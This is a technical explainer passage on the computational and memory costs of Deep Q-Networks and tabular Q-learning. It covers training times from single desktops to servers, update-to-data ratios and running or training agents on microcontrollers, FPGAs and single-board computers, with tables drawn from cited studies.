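| Algorithm | Minutes, basic | Minutes, exploration | Model size, basic | Score, basic | Score, exploration |
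|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 9 | 14 | 0 KB | 4 | 0 |
| DQN, Tianshou library | 12 | 549 | 64 KB | 51 | 0 |
| DQN, bsuite's own version | 90 | 285 | 48 KB | 77 | 0 |
| Rainbow | 19 | 338 | 142 KB | 4 | 2 |
| PPO | 44 | 804 | 74 KB | 28 | 3 |
| Boot DQN | 458 | 2,902 | 1,896 KB | 73 | 33 |

DQN was among the algorithms that used the least time and memory. On the basic tasks, the Tianshou version took only three minutes longer than random play, so running the simulated task probably took most of the time.

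The two versions of DQN differed more from each other than from some of the other algorithms. The bsuite version had a slightly smaller network and a higher step size. It took more than seven times as long as the other version on the basic tasks and scored much higher. Dizon-Paradis and colleagues suspect that this is because the two programs update weights, choose actions and use the buffer differently. The published running time of one DQN program is therefore a poor guide to how long another will take.

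More elaborate algorithms did not reliably perform well enough to justify their extra memory and computation. Rainbow, which had been far better than DQN on Atari, scored no better than random play on the basic tasks. Dizon-Paradis and colleagues think methods like it had too little experience for the number of weights they train. Boot DQN used about 40 times as much memory as bsuite's DQN and took five to ten times as long, but it was the only algorithm to make real progress on exploration.

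The model sizes do not include the replay buffer. In Deep Sea, one of the exploration tasks, the network receives one number for each square of a grid of up to 50 × 50. At four bytes per number, storing 10,000 states from the largest grid takes 100 MB, hundreds of times the reported model sizes.

Deep Sea is also a clear case for a table. Only the agent's square changes, and there are two actions, so a table needs at most 2 × 2,500 = 5,000 entries for the largest grid. The DQN for that grid has 164,000 weights, because each of its 2,500 inputs connects to 64 units. A table would need about a thirtieth of the space, though it would not solve the exploration problem by itself.

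Dizon-Paradis and colleagues estimate that training 468 DQN agents, one for each variant, would take 27 days on a single machine, or about 80 minutes per agent on average. They conclude that 27 days is unacceptable for most applications, but 80 minutes for a single agent is acceptable in most projects unless the designer has to repeat the training many times to find good settings.

### Training on one desktop computer today

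In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) designed BTR, a DQN variant, to train quickly on a single machine. The table lists its training times alongside the earlier ones, all for 200 million Atari frames.

| Agent | Main hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Core i7, no GPU | about 116 days (estimate) |
| DQN, DeepMind's program | two GTX 980 Ti | 10.5 days |
| DQN with cuDNN | two GTX 980 Ti | 3 days |
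| Rainbow | desktop, RTX 4090 | 35 hours |
| BTR | desktop, RTX 4090 | 11.5 hours |
| BTR | desktop, RTX 2080 Ti | 32 hours |
| BTR | desktop, RTX 3070 | 52 hours |
| BTR | server, A100 | 22 hours |
| BTR | server, H100 | 15 hours |

BTR trains three times as fast as Rainbow on the same kind of desktop, although its network, with 2.9 million weights, is larger than the original DQN's. Most of the speedup comes from processing more data at once. BTR plays 64 copies of a game in parallel and takes one gradient step on 256 transitions after each round of 64 actions. It therefore takes 781,000 gradient steps, compared with Rainbow's 12.5 million, and trains on 200 million sampled transitions instead of 400 million. A GPU also processes a batch of 256 transitions in much less than eight times the time it needs for Rainbow's batch of 32. When Clark and colleagues played one copy at a time, training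 took more than four times as long, though the agent scored somewhat higher.

One version of the Deep Q-Network adds a layer that divides each filter's output into a 6 × 6 grid and keeps only the largest value in each cell. The fully connected layers then receive fewer inputs, which cuts the network's total number of weights by 77 per cent. The size of those layers also no longer depends on the image's resolution.

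BTR ran faster on the RTX 4090 desktop than on either server, although the servers' GPUs are designed for this kind of work. Clark and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was running the games. How fast the games run depends on the number and speed of the CPU cores, so a faster GPU would not help much. The agent used about 15 GB of memory, not counting the games, so it fits on an ordinary desktop.

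In the same comparison, BTR's interquartile mean score was 7.4 times the human reference level, and Rainbow's was 1.9 times. DreamerV3 reached 9.6 times, but its network had 200 million weights and needed 7.7 days on an A100, compared with 0.9 days for BTR. These scores use the best test result during training, which can hide a later collapse in performance.

PQN, the method without a replay buffer described earlier, can be faster still. On an A100, it trained for 400 million frames in 2 hours, while BTR took 22 hours for 200 million. But its interquartile mean on five games was 3.9, compared with 12.2 for BTR. PQN was faster partly because its implementation used a compiled library and a faster simulator.

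### What the data cost

All these times assume a simulator that produces experience as fast as the computer can use it. On a physical machine, DQN's 38 days of experience would take 38 days to collect, however fast the computer is.

If a robot makes 15 decisions a second, its computer may be idle most of the time. Roderick and colleagues' program took about 62 gradient steps a second, so on the same hardware the robot could take four gradient steps after each decision, 16 times as many as the original DQN. If the extra steps help the robot learn more from each transition, it needs less practice.

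Researchers call the number of gradient steps per transition the update-to-data ratio, σ. It is 1/4 for DQN and 1/64 for BTR. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, write the computation C needed to reach a given level of performance as:

C ∝ σ × N × D

Here N is the size of the network and D is the number of transitions the agent needs, which depends on σ and N. The formula leaves out the batch size, the number of transitions in each gradient step, because a GPU can process those transitions in parallel. It suits the fully connected networks in the experiments, where computation is proportional to the number of weights. For a convolutional network such as DQN's, N should be the number of multiplications instead.

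Suppose doubling σ reduces the practice an agent needs from 100 hours to 70. Computation then rises by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. If computation cost $10 before, the change saves 30 hours of practice for an extra $4. This is worthwhile if an hour of practice costs more than about 13 cents, as it does on almost any robot. In a fast simulator, an hour may cost less, in which case the lower σ is cheaper. Fu and colleagues express this choice as a single budget, C + δD, where δ is the price of a transition relative to computation.

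Gradient steps must run one after another, so a higher σ makes training take longer. Spending the same amount of computation on a wider network adds less time because a GPU can do the extra multiplications in parallel, but the wider network needs more memory.

The earlier *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found a regular relationship between the data and computation needed to reach a given performance. Its fits to small experiments correctly predicted the requirements of much larger ones. A designer could therefore run a few small experiments before deciding how much data and computation to use in a large one. Fu and colleagues later studied how to divide computation between network size and gradient steps, which the earlier paper did not examine.

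They varied the width of the hidden layers from 256 to 4,096 units, the batch size from 4 to 4,096 transitions, and σ from 1 to 8. To measure generalisation, they held out some transitions from training and tracked the temporal-difference error on them. In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to crawl, larger batches reduced the error on the training transitions at every network width. On the held-out transitions, though, larger batches made the error of the narrow networks level off or rise. Wider networks could use larger batches without this problem.

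Fu and colleagues call this effect TD-overfitting and attribute it to the targets. A small network shares its weights among many dissimilar states, so its estimates for the next state are often poor. A larger batch gives a more precise gradient, which makes the network fit those poor targets more closely.

They tested the explanation by training a second network to match the first one's targets without influencing them. When the targets came from a network 512 units wide, even a second network 2,048 units wide had a high error on held-out transitions. When the targets came from a network 2,048 units wide, a second network of 512 or 1,024 units could match them fairly well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network learning from them.

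A small network therefore saves less time than its size suggests, because it cannot benefit from the large batches that make a GPU efficient. A higher σ also reduces the largest useful batch size, so someone who increases the number of gradient steps should expect to reduce the batch size. These results come from actor-critic methods for simulated robots, which learn values much as DQN does but from joint measurements instead of images, so the best settings for an Atari network may be different.

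## Can a Deep Q-Network run, or learn, on a small device?

A small device can run a trained Q-network far more easily than it can train one. Microcontrollers are single-chip computers, typically with only kilobytes of working memory. In published measurements, they still computed the output of a network with about 5,000 weights 150 to 24,000 times a second. Researchers have trained DQN on single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi, but the microcontroller demonstrations described below used other algorithms.

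### What the device has to store

A microcontroller has two main memories. Flash keeps its contents without power but is slow to write, and SRAM is the fast working memory. *On-Device Training of Deep Neural Networks on Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (Deutel, 2025) lists two typical boards, the Raspberry Pi Pico and the Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, each with 256 KB of SRAM and 1 or 2 MB of flash.

A trained network's weights no longer change, so they can stay in flash. The working memory (SRAM) only has to hold the outputs of the current layer and the one before it. During training the weights do change, so they have to be in SRAM too, along with the outputs of every layer and everything else the algorithm needs to update the weights. In slides on training neural networks on small chips, Wang (2026) puts the memory needed for training at about ten times that needed for running the network.

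The table applies this to the small network from the previous section, which has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units, four actions and 4,996 weights. It leaves out layer outputs and program code. Unlike DQN, Stream-Q stores no transitions.

| What the device does | Numbers per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network, 8-bit weights | 1 | 5 KB |
| Runs the network, 32-bit weights | 1 | 20 KB |
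| Trains with Stream-Q | 3 | 60 KB |
| Trains with DQN, not counting the buffer | 5 | 100 KB |
| Trains with DQN, including 10,000 transitions | 5 | 860 KB |

### Tables on very small hardware

A table needs much less. tinymind's *Table-Based Q-Learning in Under 1KB* describes a complete Q-learner for a maze with six positions and six actions. The page gives the total for code and data as 869 bytes, although its size listing adds up to 849. Of those 849 bytes, 493 are program code, which can stay in flash. The program uses fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed position for the binary point, so the chip does not need floating-point hardware.

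Tables can handle practical problems as well as toy ones like the six-position maze. *QMA* (Meyer and Turau, 2021) uses one to decide when industrial sensors should transmit by radio. If two sensors transmit at once, their packets can collide and be lost. QMA divides time into a repeating cycle of 54 slots, and the state is the number of the current slot. In each slot, a sensor with a packet to send can wait, transmit if the channel appears free, or transmit immediately. The table has 54 × 3 = 162 entries, which take up 324 bytes at two bytes each.

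With a step size of 0.5 and whole-number rewards, the chip can shift a number by one binary digit in each update instead of multiplying by the step size. In a simulation, two sensors that could not receive each other's signals sent packets to a third device. At 25 packets a second, QMA delivered 97 per cent of them, while the standard access methods delivered less than 3.5 per cent.

Meyer and Turau tried adding more information to the state, such as the number of packets waiting in the sensor's queue. This made the schedule worse, because sensors learned to transmit whenever their queue was full, even in a slot that a neighbour was using. They instead used queue length to control exploration. A sensor whose queue is longer than its neighbours' takes random actions more often, up to 30 per cent of the time, so it starts looking for a new schedule when the old one stops working.

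A designer can also build the table and its update rule directly into a circuit. Bazmalah et al. (2026) did this in *Resource-efficient and low-power implementation of the Q-learning algorithm on FPGA*, using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic a designer can reconfigure after manufacture. With 1,024 states, four actions and 16 bits per entry, the table takes 8 KB. The circuit's dynamic power, the part that depends on its activity, was 40 milliwatts. On a different FPGA, the same design used 21 milliwatts, compared with 52 and 82 for two versions of an earlier circuit.

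Part of the saving comes from writing a new value to the table only if it is larger than the old one, so an entry can never fall. This works in Bazmalah et al.'s grid world if outcomes are fixed and the estimates start low. If outcomes are random, a single lucky reward can raise an entry permanently.

QMA also keeps the larger of two values, but it first subtracts a small penalty from the old one. Suppose an entry has reached 10 by luck and its target is now always 4. With a penalty of 2 and a step size of 1, the entry falls to 8, then 6, then 4, and stays there.

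### Shrinking a trained network

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. For example, if all the weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27, a program can store each one in 8 bits as a whole number from −127 to 127 and multiply it by 0.01 when needed. A weight of 0.537 becomes 54, which stands for 0.54. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the 2015 Atari network from 6.8 MB to 1.7 MB and lets the chip do most of its arithmetic with whole numbers.

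These rounding errors matter only if they change which action has the highest value. In the example of a generated level, running at once was worth 6.11 and waiting one step was worth 6.05. If the network's outputs also have 8 bits and cover the range from −10 to 10, neighbouring values are about 0.08 apart, so the two actions can round to the same value. One remedy is to keep the small last layer at higher precision.

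Errors can also build up over time in a network that carries information from one step to the next. *Sim-to-Real* examined quantisation in a motor controller that does this with LSTM cells, and tested the controller on a real motor.

Coarse weights are a greater problem during training. With the settings Elsayed and colleagues used, Stream-Q changes a weight by at most 0.0003 in one step. If storable values are 0.01 apart, ordinary rounding discards every update. A designer can avoid this by training at higher precision and quantising the finished network. The table-based systems avoid it by using large step sizes, 0.5 in QMA and 0.875 in the FPGA circuit. However, large steps average out less of the randomness in rewards.

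Pruning removes weights that contribute little. If a designer removes individual weights, the program has to store the positions of those that remain. For example, keeping a tenth of the Atari network's weights leaves about 169,000. With one byte for each weight and two for its position, they take about 508 KB, which is only 70 per cent less than the full network's 1.7 MB. Removing whole units avoids storing positions and also speeds up the calculation on ordinary hardware. Either way, the designer has to check how well the pruned agent still plays.

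Smaller inputs reduce both memory and computation. Two images of 32 by 32 pixels contain 2,048 numbers, compared with 28,224 in DQN's usual four images of 84 by 84. The first fully connected layer shrinks the most, because its size depends on the number of outputs from the convolutional layers. But a ball that covers a few pixels at the original resolution may disappear at the lower one.

Another approach is to run the whole network only when necessary. In *RAPID-RL*, Kosta, Anwar and colleagues (2021) added outputs after each of the early convolutional layers of a Rainbow agent. Each added output has a confidence score. If the score is above 0.7, the program takes that output's action and skips the remaining layers. A drone in open space might need only the first layer, while one surrounded by obstacles needs them all.

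On four Atari games, this method cut the number of operations to 34 per cent of the original while keeping at least 88 per cent of the score. In simulated drone flight, it used 25 per cent of the operations and kept 91 per cent of the performance. These figures are counts of operations, not measurements of time or energy. The method also needs more memory, because the extra outputs and confidence scores more than double the number of weights, based on the layer sizes that Kosta and colleagues list. It therefore suits a device that is short of computing time or energy but has memory to spare.

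### Measured speeds

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2024), in *RLtools*, measured how long several small devices take to run a control network with 13 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs, or 5,316 weights in all. The outputs are continuous commands, but a DQN with four actions and the same layers would take about as long. The table gives times in microseconds for ordinary code, code that uses the chip maker's mathematics library, and Eschmann and colleagues' own optimised code.

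| Device | Ordinary code | Maker's library | Optimised code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone | 743 | 478 | 293 |
| Pixhawk 6C, a flight controller | 133 | 93 | 53 |
| Teensy 4.1 | 64 | 45 | 41 |
| ESP32 | 4,282 | 279 | 333 |
| ESP32-C3 | 8,716 | 6,950 | 6,645 |

The Crazyflie's processor, which has 192 KB of memory and runs at 168 MHz, can compute the network's output 3,400 times a second. Better software made the same calculation 15 times faster on the ESP32. The slowest device, the ESP32-C3, has no floating-point hardware but can still make 150 decisions a second, ten times as many as DQN makes in an Atari game.

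A network for images is much more demanding, and on these chips speed can be as much of an obstacle as memory. The Teensy's time of 41 microseconds corresponds to about 126 million multiplications a second. At that rate, one pass through the 2015 Atari network would take 74 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 67 milliseconds between decisions. The Crazyflie would need about half a second. The 6.8 MB of weights would fit in the Teensy's 16 MB of off-chip memory, but reading them from there would slow the calculation further.

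### Training on graphics boards and single-board computers

Many robots carry an embedded graphics board, which is a small computer with its own GPU. DQN with its usual settings can need more memory than these boards have. Li and colleagues measured 40.4 GB for an Atari agent, while Nvidia's AGX Xavier has 16 GB and its AGX Orin has 32 GB.

They use a compact buffer of the kind described earlier, with four-byte links in place of duplicate images. In the ideal case this would cut memory use by about 75 per cent, to roughly 10 GB. Collecting the images for a training sample then takes more memory accesses, so the program fetches the next sample in the background while the current gradient step runs. It also adjusts the batch size during training, increasing it to catch up when the agent has used a larger share of its time than of its planned training data. On simple control tasks, the complete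 system reduced average running time by 39 per cent on the Xavier and 8 per cent on the Orin.

In *Learning On-device for Autonomous Game Playing*, Fernandes (2025) trained agents on a smaller board, the Jetson Orin Nano. Fernandes cut the replay buffer from 100,000 transitions to 50,000 to prevent the board from shutting down. Each agent played 2,500 games of each type, and a game of Pong ended at 11 points instead of the usual 21. The table shows the best average score during training, with the training time in brackets.

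| Agent | Memory | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.5 GB | 0.5 (4 h 16 min) | 8.1 (2 h 52 min) | 221 (4 h 21 min) |
| DQN | 3 GB | 2.5 (4 h 29 min) | 16.8 (4 h 24 min) | 262 (3 h 58 min) |
| Double DQN | 4 GB | 9.6 (7 h 42 min) | 24.7 (4 h 25 min) | 322 (5 h 52 min) |

In Fernandes's comparison, DQN never won a game of Pong, while Double DQN first won after 1,746 games and won regularly by the end. But the Double DQN also had a dueling network and prioritised replay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of double Q-learning. Fernandes describes the Double DQN as beating the human average of 31 in Breakout because its best single game reached 74 points, but its best average was only 24.7.

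The smaller buffer may have slowed learning. After 1,000 games of Breakout, DQN on the board averaged 10.4 points, compared with 15.4 on a desktop computer with the full buffer. Storing the transitions more compactly might have made the reduction unnecessary, since 100,000 transitions at DQN's usual image size can fit in 0.7 GB.

A Raspberry Pi 4 can train DQN without using a GPU if the state is a short list of measurements. In *Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Brain-Inspired Computing*, Ni, Abraham and colleagues (2023) timed how long agents took to reach a target score on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander).

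| Task | DQN, desktop | DQN, Raspberry Pi | Random features, Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 36 s | 7 min | 72 s |
| Acrobot | 14 min | 1 h 57 min | 8 min |
| LunarLander | 1 h 30 min | 14 h 19 min | 4 h 1 min |

The Raspberry Pi took about ten times as long as the desktop processor, but its rated power is 6 watts, compared with 65 for the desktop. If both ran at their rated power throughout, training on LunarLander would use about 86 watt-hours on the Raspberry Pi and 97 on the desktop. These estimates suggest that a smaller computer does not necessarily use much less energy to train the same agent.

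The last column shows Ni and colleagues' own method, a form of linear approximation. It converts the state into 6,000 fixed features by taking random weighted sums of the measurements and computing their sines and cosines. Training changes only the weights in the final sum, so the method does not need backpropagation. It was between 3.6 and 15 times as fast as DQN on the Raspberry Pi, partly because it learned well from batches of 4 or 10 transitions, while DQN used 64. Both methods had a practically unlimited replay buffer, so the experiment does not show how either would perform with little memory.

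### Programmable chips

An FPGA can do many multiplications at once, and its designer can choose how many bits each number has. *Reinforcement Learning for Hardware Acceleration and System-Level Optimization* (Kheddar, 2026) surveys more than 120 studies of reinforcement learning on FPGAs and other integrated circuits, covering tabular, DQN and actor-critic methods. Many of these systems still rely on an ordinary processor to simulate the environment or manage the data, while the specialised circuit does most of the learning or runs the network.

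Memory is again the main difficulty for a DQN. The FPGA on which Bazmalah et al. first tested their circuit has about 2 MB of block memory. That is enough for the Atari network's weights at 8 bits each, but most of the data used in training, especially the replay buffer, has to be stored in separate memory chips, which are slower and use more power.

An FPGA suits a DQN best when the state consists of a few measurements and the network and replay buffer are small. It takes more design work than a microcontroller. A custom integrated circuit can use even less power, but its logic is fixed once it is made.

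### Training on microcontrollers

Eschmann and colleagues say they were the first to train a deep reinforcement learning agent for continuous control on a microcontroller. They used SAC, an actor-critic method with a replay buffer, on a Teensy 4.1 to train the agent to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum. Training took 10,000 steps.

A rough memory estimate shows why this was possible. The pendulum's state is three numbers, so a transition takes 36 bytes and a buffer of 10,000 takes 360 KB. SAC uses an actor, two critics and two target critics, each with about 4,500 weights. These networks, their gradients and the running averages take about 255 KB. The total, roughly 615 KB, fits in the Teensy's 1,024 KB of on-chip memory but not in the Crazyflie's 192 KB.

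By the same reasoning, a small DQN should also be able to learn on a Teensy. The network with eight inputs needs 860 KB of memory, including a buffer of 10,000 transitions. Each gradient step involves about 620,000 multiplications and would take 5 milliseconds at the speed measured for running a network. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second and trains after every fourth one needs 12.5 gradient steps a second, which would take about 6 per cent of the chip's time. This is an estimate rather than a demonstration, and backpropagation may run more slowly, but the estimate leaves a wide margin.

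In *Tiny deep reinforcement learning for compute constrained agents*, Tayari (2026) also chose the inverted pendulum, with less than 520 KB of SRAM. The thesis looks at how an agent can learn without supervision when it observes only part of the state. Its abstract refers to deep reinforcement learning in general, so it is not evidence about DQN specifically.

Balancing a pendulum is a convenient test of whether a chip can learn, but success is weak evidence that it can learn harder tasks. Paldanius (2026), in *Application of the REINFORCE Algorithm in Real-Time Inverted Pendulum Control*, points out that the problem is almost linear near the upright position. A classical controller, which adds a multiple of the angle to a multiple of its rate of change, already solves it well with two adjustable numbers instead of thousands. Swinging the pendulum up from below is harder, but the state still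 has only a few measurements.

### Learning Pong from images on an ESP32-S3

In a more demanding test, Elsayed and colleagues trained Stream-Q to play Pong from images on an ESP32-S3 microcontroller. It runs at 240 MHz and has 512 KB of SRAM, and its board measures 4.5 by 2.5 centimetres. The chip simulated the game, drew the images, chose the actions and trained the network. The agent received the last two images, each 32 by 32 pixels, and could move the paddle up, move it down or keep it still.

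The network has three convolutional layers with 8, 16 and 16 filters. They reduce the 2,048 inputs to 16 numbers, which go to a fully connected layer of 32 units and then to three outputs. The total is 4,539 weights. For each weight, Stream-Q stores three four-byte numbers: its value, its eligibility trace and the running maximum that limits its updates. These take 54 KB. The running mean and variance of every input take another 16 KB, which gives the total of about 70 KB that Elsayed and colleagues report.

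At 12 bytes per weight, 512 KB holds at most about 43,000 weights if it stores nothing else. If the program also keeps the latest gradient in a separate list, the limit falls to about 33,000. The input statistics, layer outputs, game and other working data reduce the limit further. The network that Elsayed and colleagues used for Atari games has about 179,000 weights when all 18 actions are available, so it would need 2.1 MB.

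The Pong network would fit on the same chip, but a useful replay buffer would not. The network and the numbers needed to train it would take 91 KB, leaving room for about 400 images if nothing else used the memory. A million images of this size would take about 1 GB. In the Atari experiments, DQN learned poorly with small and even moderate buffers.

Over five runs of 500,000 steps each, the agent won an average of about 45 per cent of its games in the first 50,000 steps and about 97 per cent in the last 50,000. The opponent was weak, since the agent won those early games while still choosing at least 80 per cent of its actions at random. The opponent moved at no more than 70 per cent of the paddle's full speed, and its error in judging the ball's height typically reached 15 pixels on a field 42 pixels high. The result shows that a network can learn from images on such a chip, but it is not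 comparable to beating the opponent in Atari Pong.

In a simulated game, the agent also avoids many of the difficulties of a physical machine, such as delayed sensors, worn motors and having to return to a starting position. Elsayed and colleagues used Stream-AC to train a physical four-legged robot to turn towards a given direction. After 6 hours the robot still consistently missed the target direction, but after 10 hours the error had almost disappeared. However, the robot processed its camera images with a large pretrained network whose weights stayed fixed, and that network would not fit on a microcontroller.

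### Training elsewhere

A device that only runs a network can receive the weights from a larger computer. If a simulator is accurate enough, the computer can do all the training before the device is switched on. Otherwise, the device can send its experience to the computer and receive new weights from time to time. Q-learning suits this arrangement because it can learn from transitions collected with older weights.

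The amount of data a robot sends depends mainly on its sensors. A robot that sends eight measurements, an action, a reward and a flag 50 times a second transmits about 2 KB a second, while one that sends 15 images of 84 by 84 pixels each second transmits about 106 KB. Sending the small network's 4,996 weights back to the robot takes 20 KB. The connection may fail, and communication delays can harm training on separate hardware, according to a project description from the University of Siegen.

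Training on another machine works less well if conditions keep changing. Meyer and Turau rejected it for their radio scheduler because collecting new data and retraining after every change in the radio network would be impractical. They also ruled out training a neural network on the sensors because it would take too much computation and memory. The later microcontroller experiments show that some small chips can do this training, but a table of 162 entries needs far less computation and memory, and it was enough for the scheduler.

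A table can use all of a chip's memory if the problem needs it. With two bytes per entry and four actions, 512 KB holds a table for four variables with 16 bins each, or eight variables with only four bins each. A device that has to learn could also use Ni and colleagues' random features, which generalise between similar states without backpropagation.

A designer can also start training on a larger computer and continue on the device. Fernandes tested continued training on a version of Breakout in which the paddle briefly holds the ball. An agent that had already learned the standard game averaged about 18 points after 1,000 games, compared with 13.5 for one that started from random weights.

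The device can save memory by training only the last layer and keeping the others fixed. In the network with eight inputs, the last layer has 260 weights, so Stream-Q would need about 3 KB for them, and the other 4,736 could stay in flash. This is linear approximation, so the device can adapt to changes that the fixed features capture, but it cannot learn new features.
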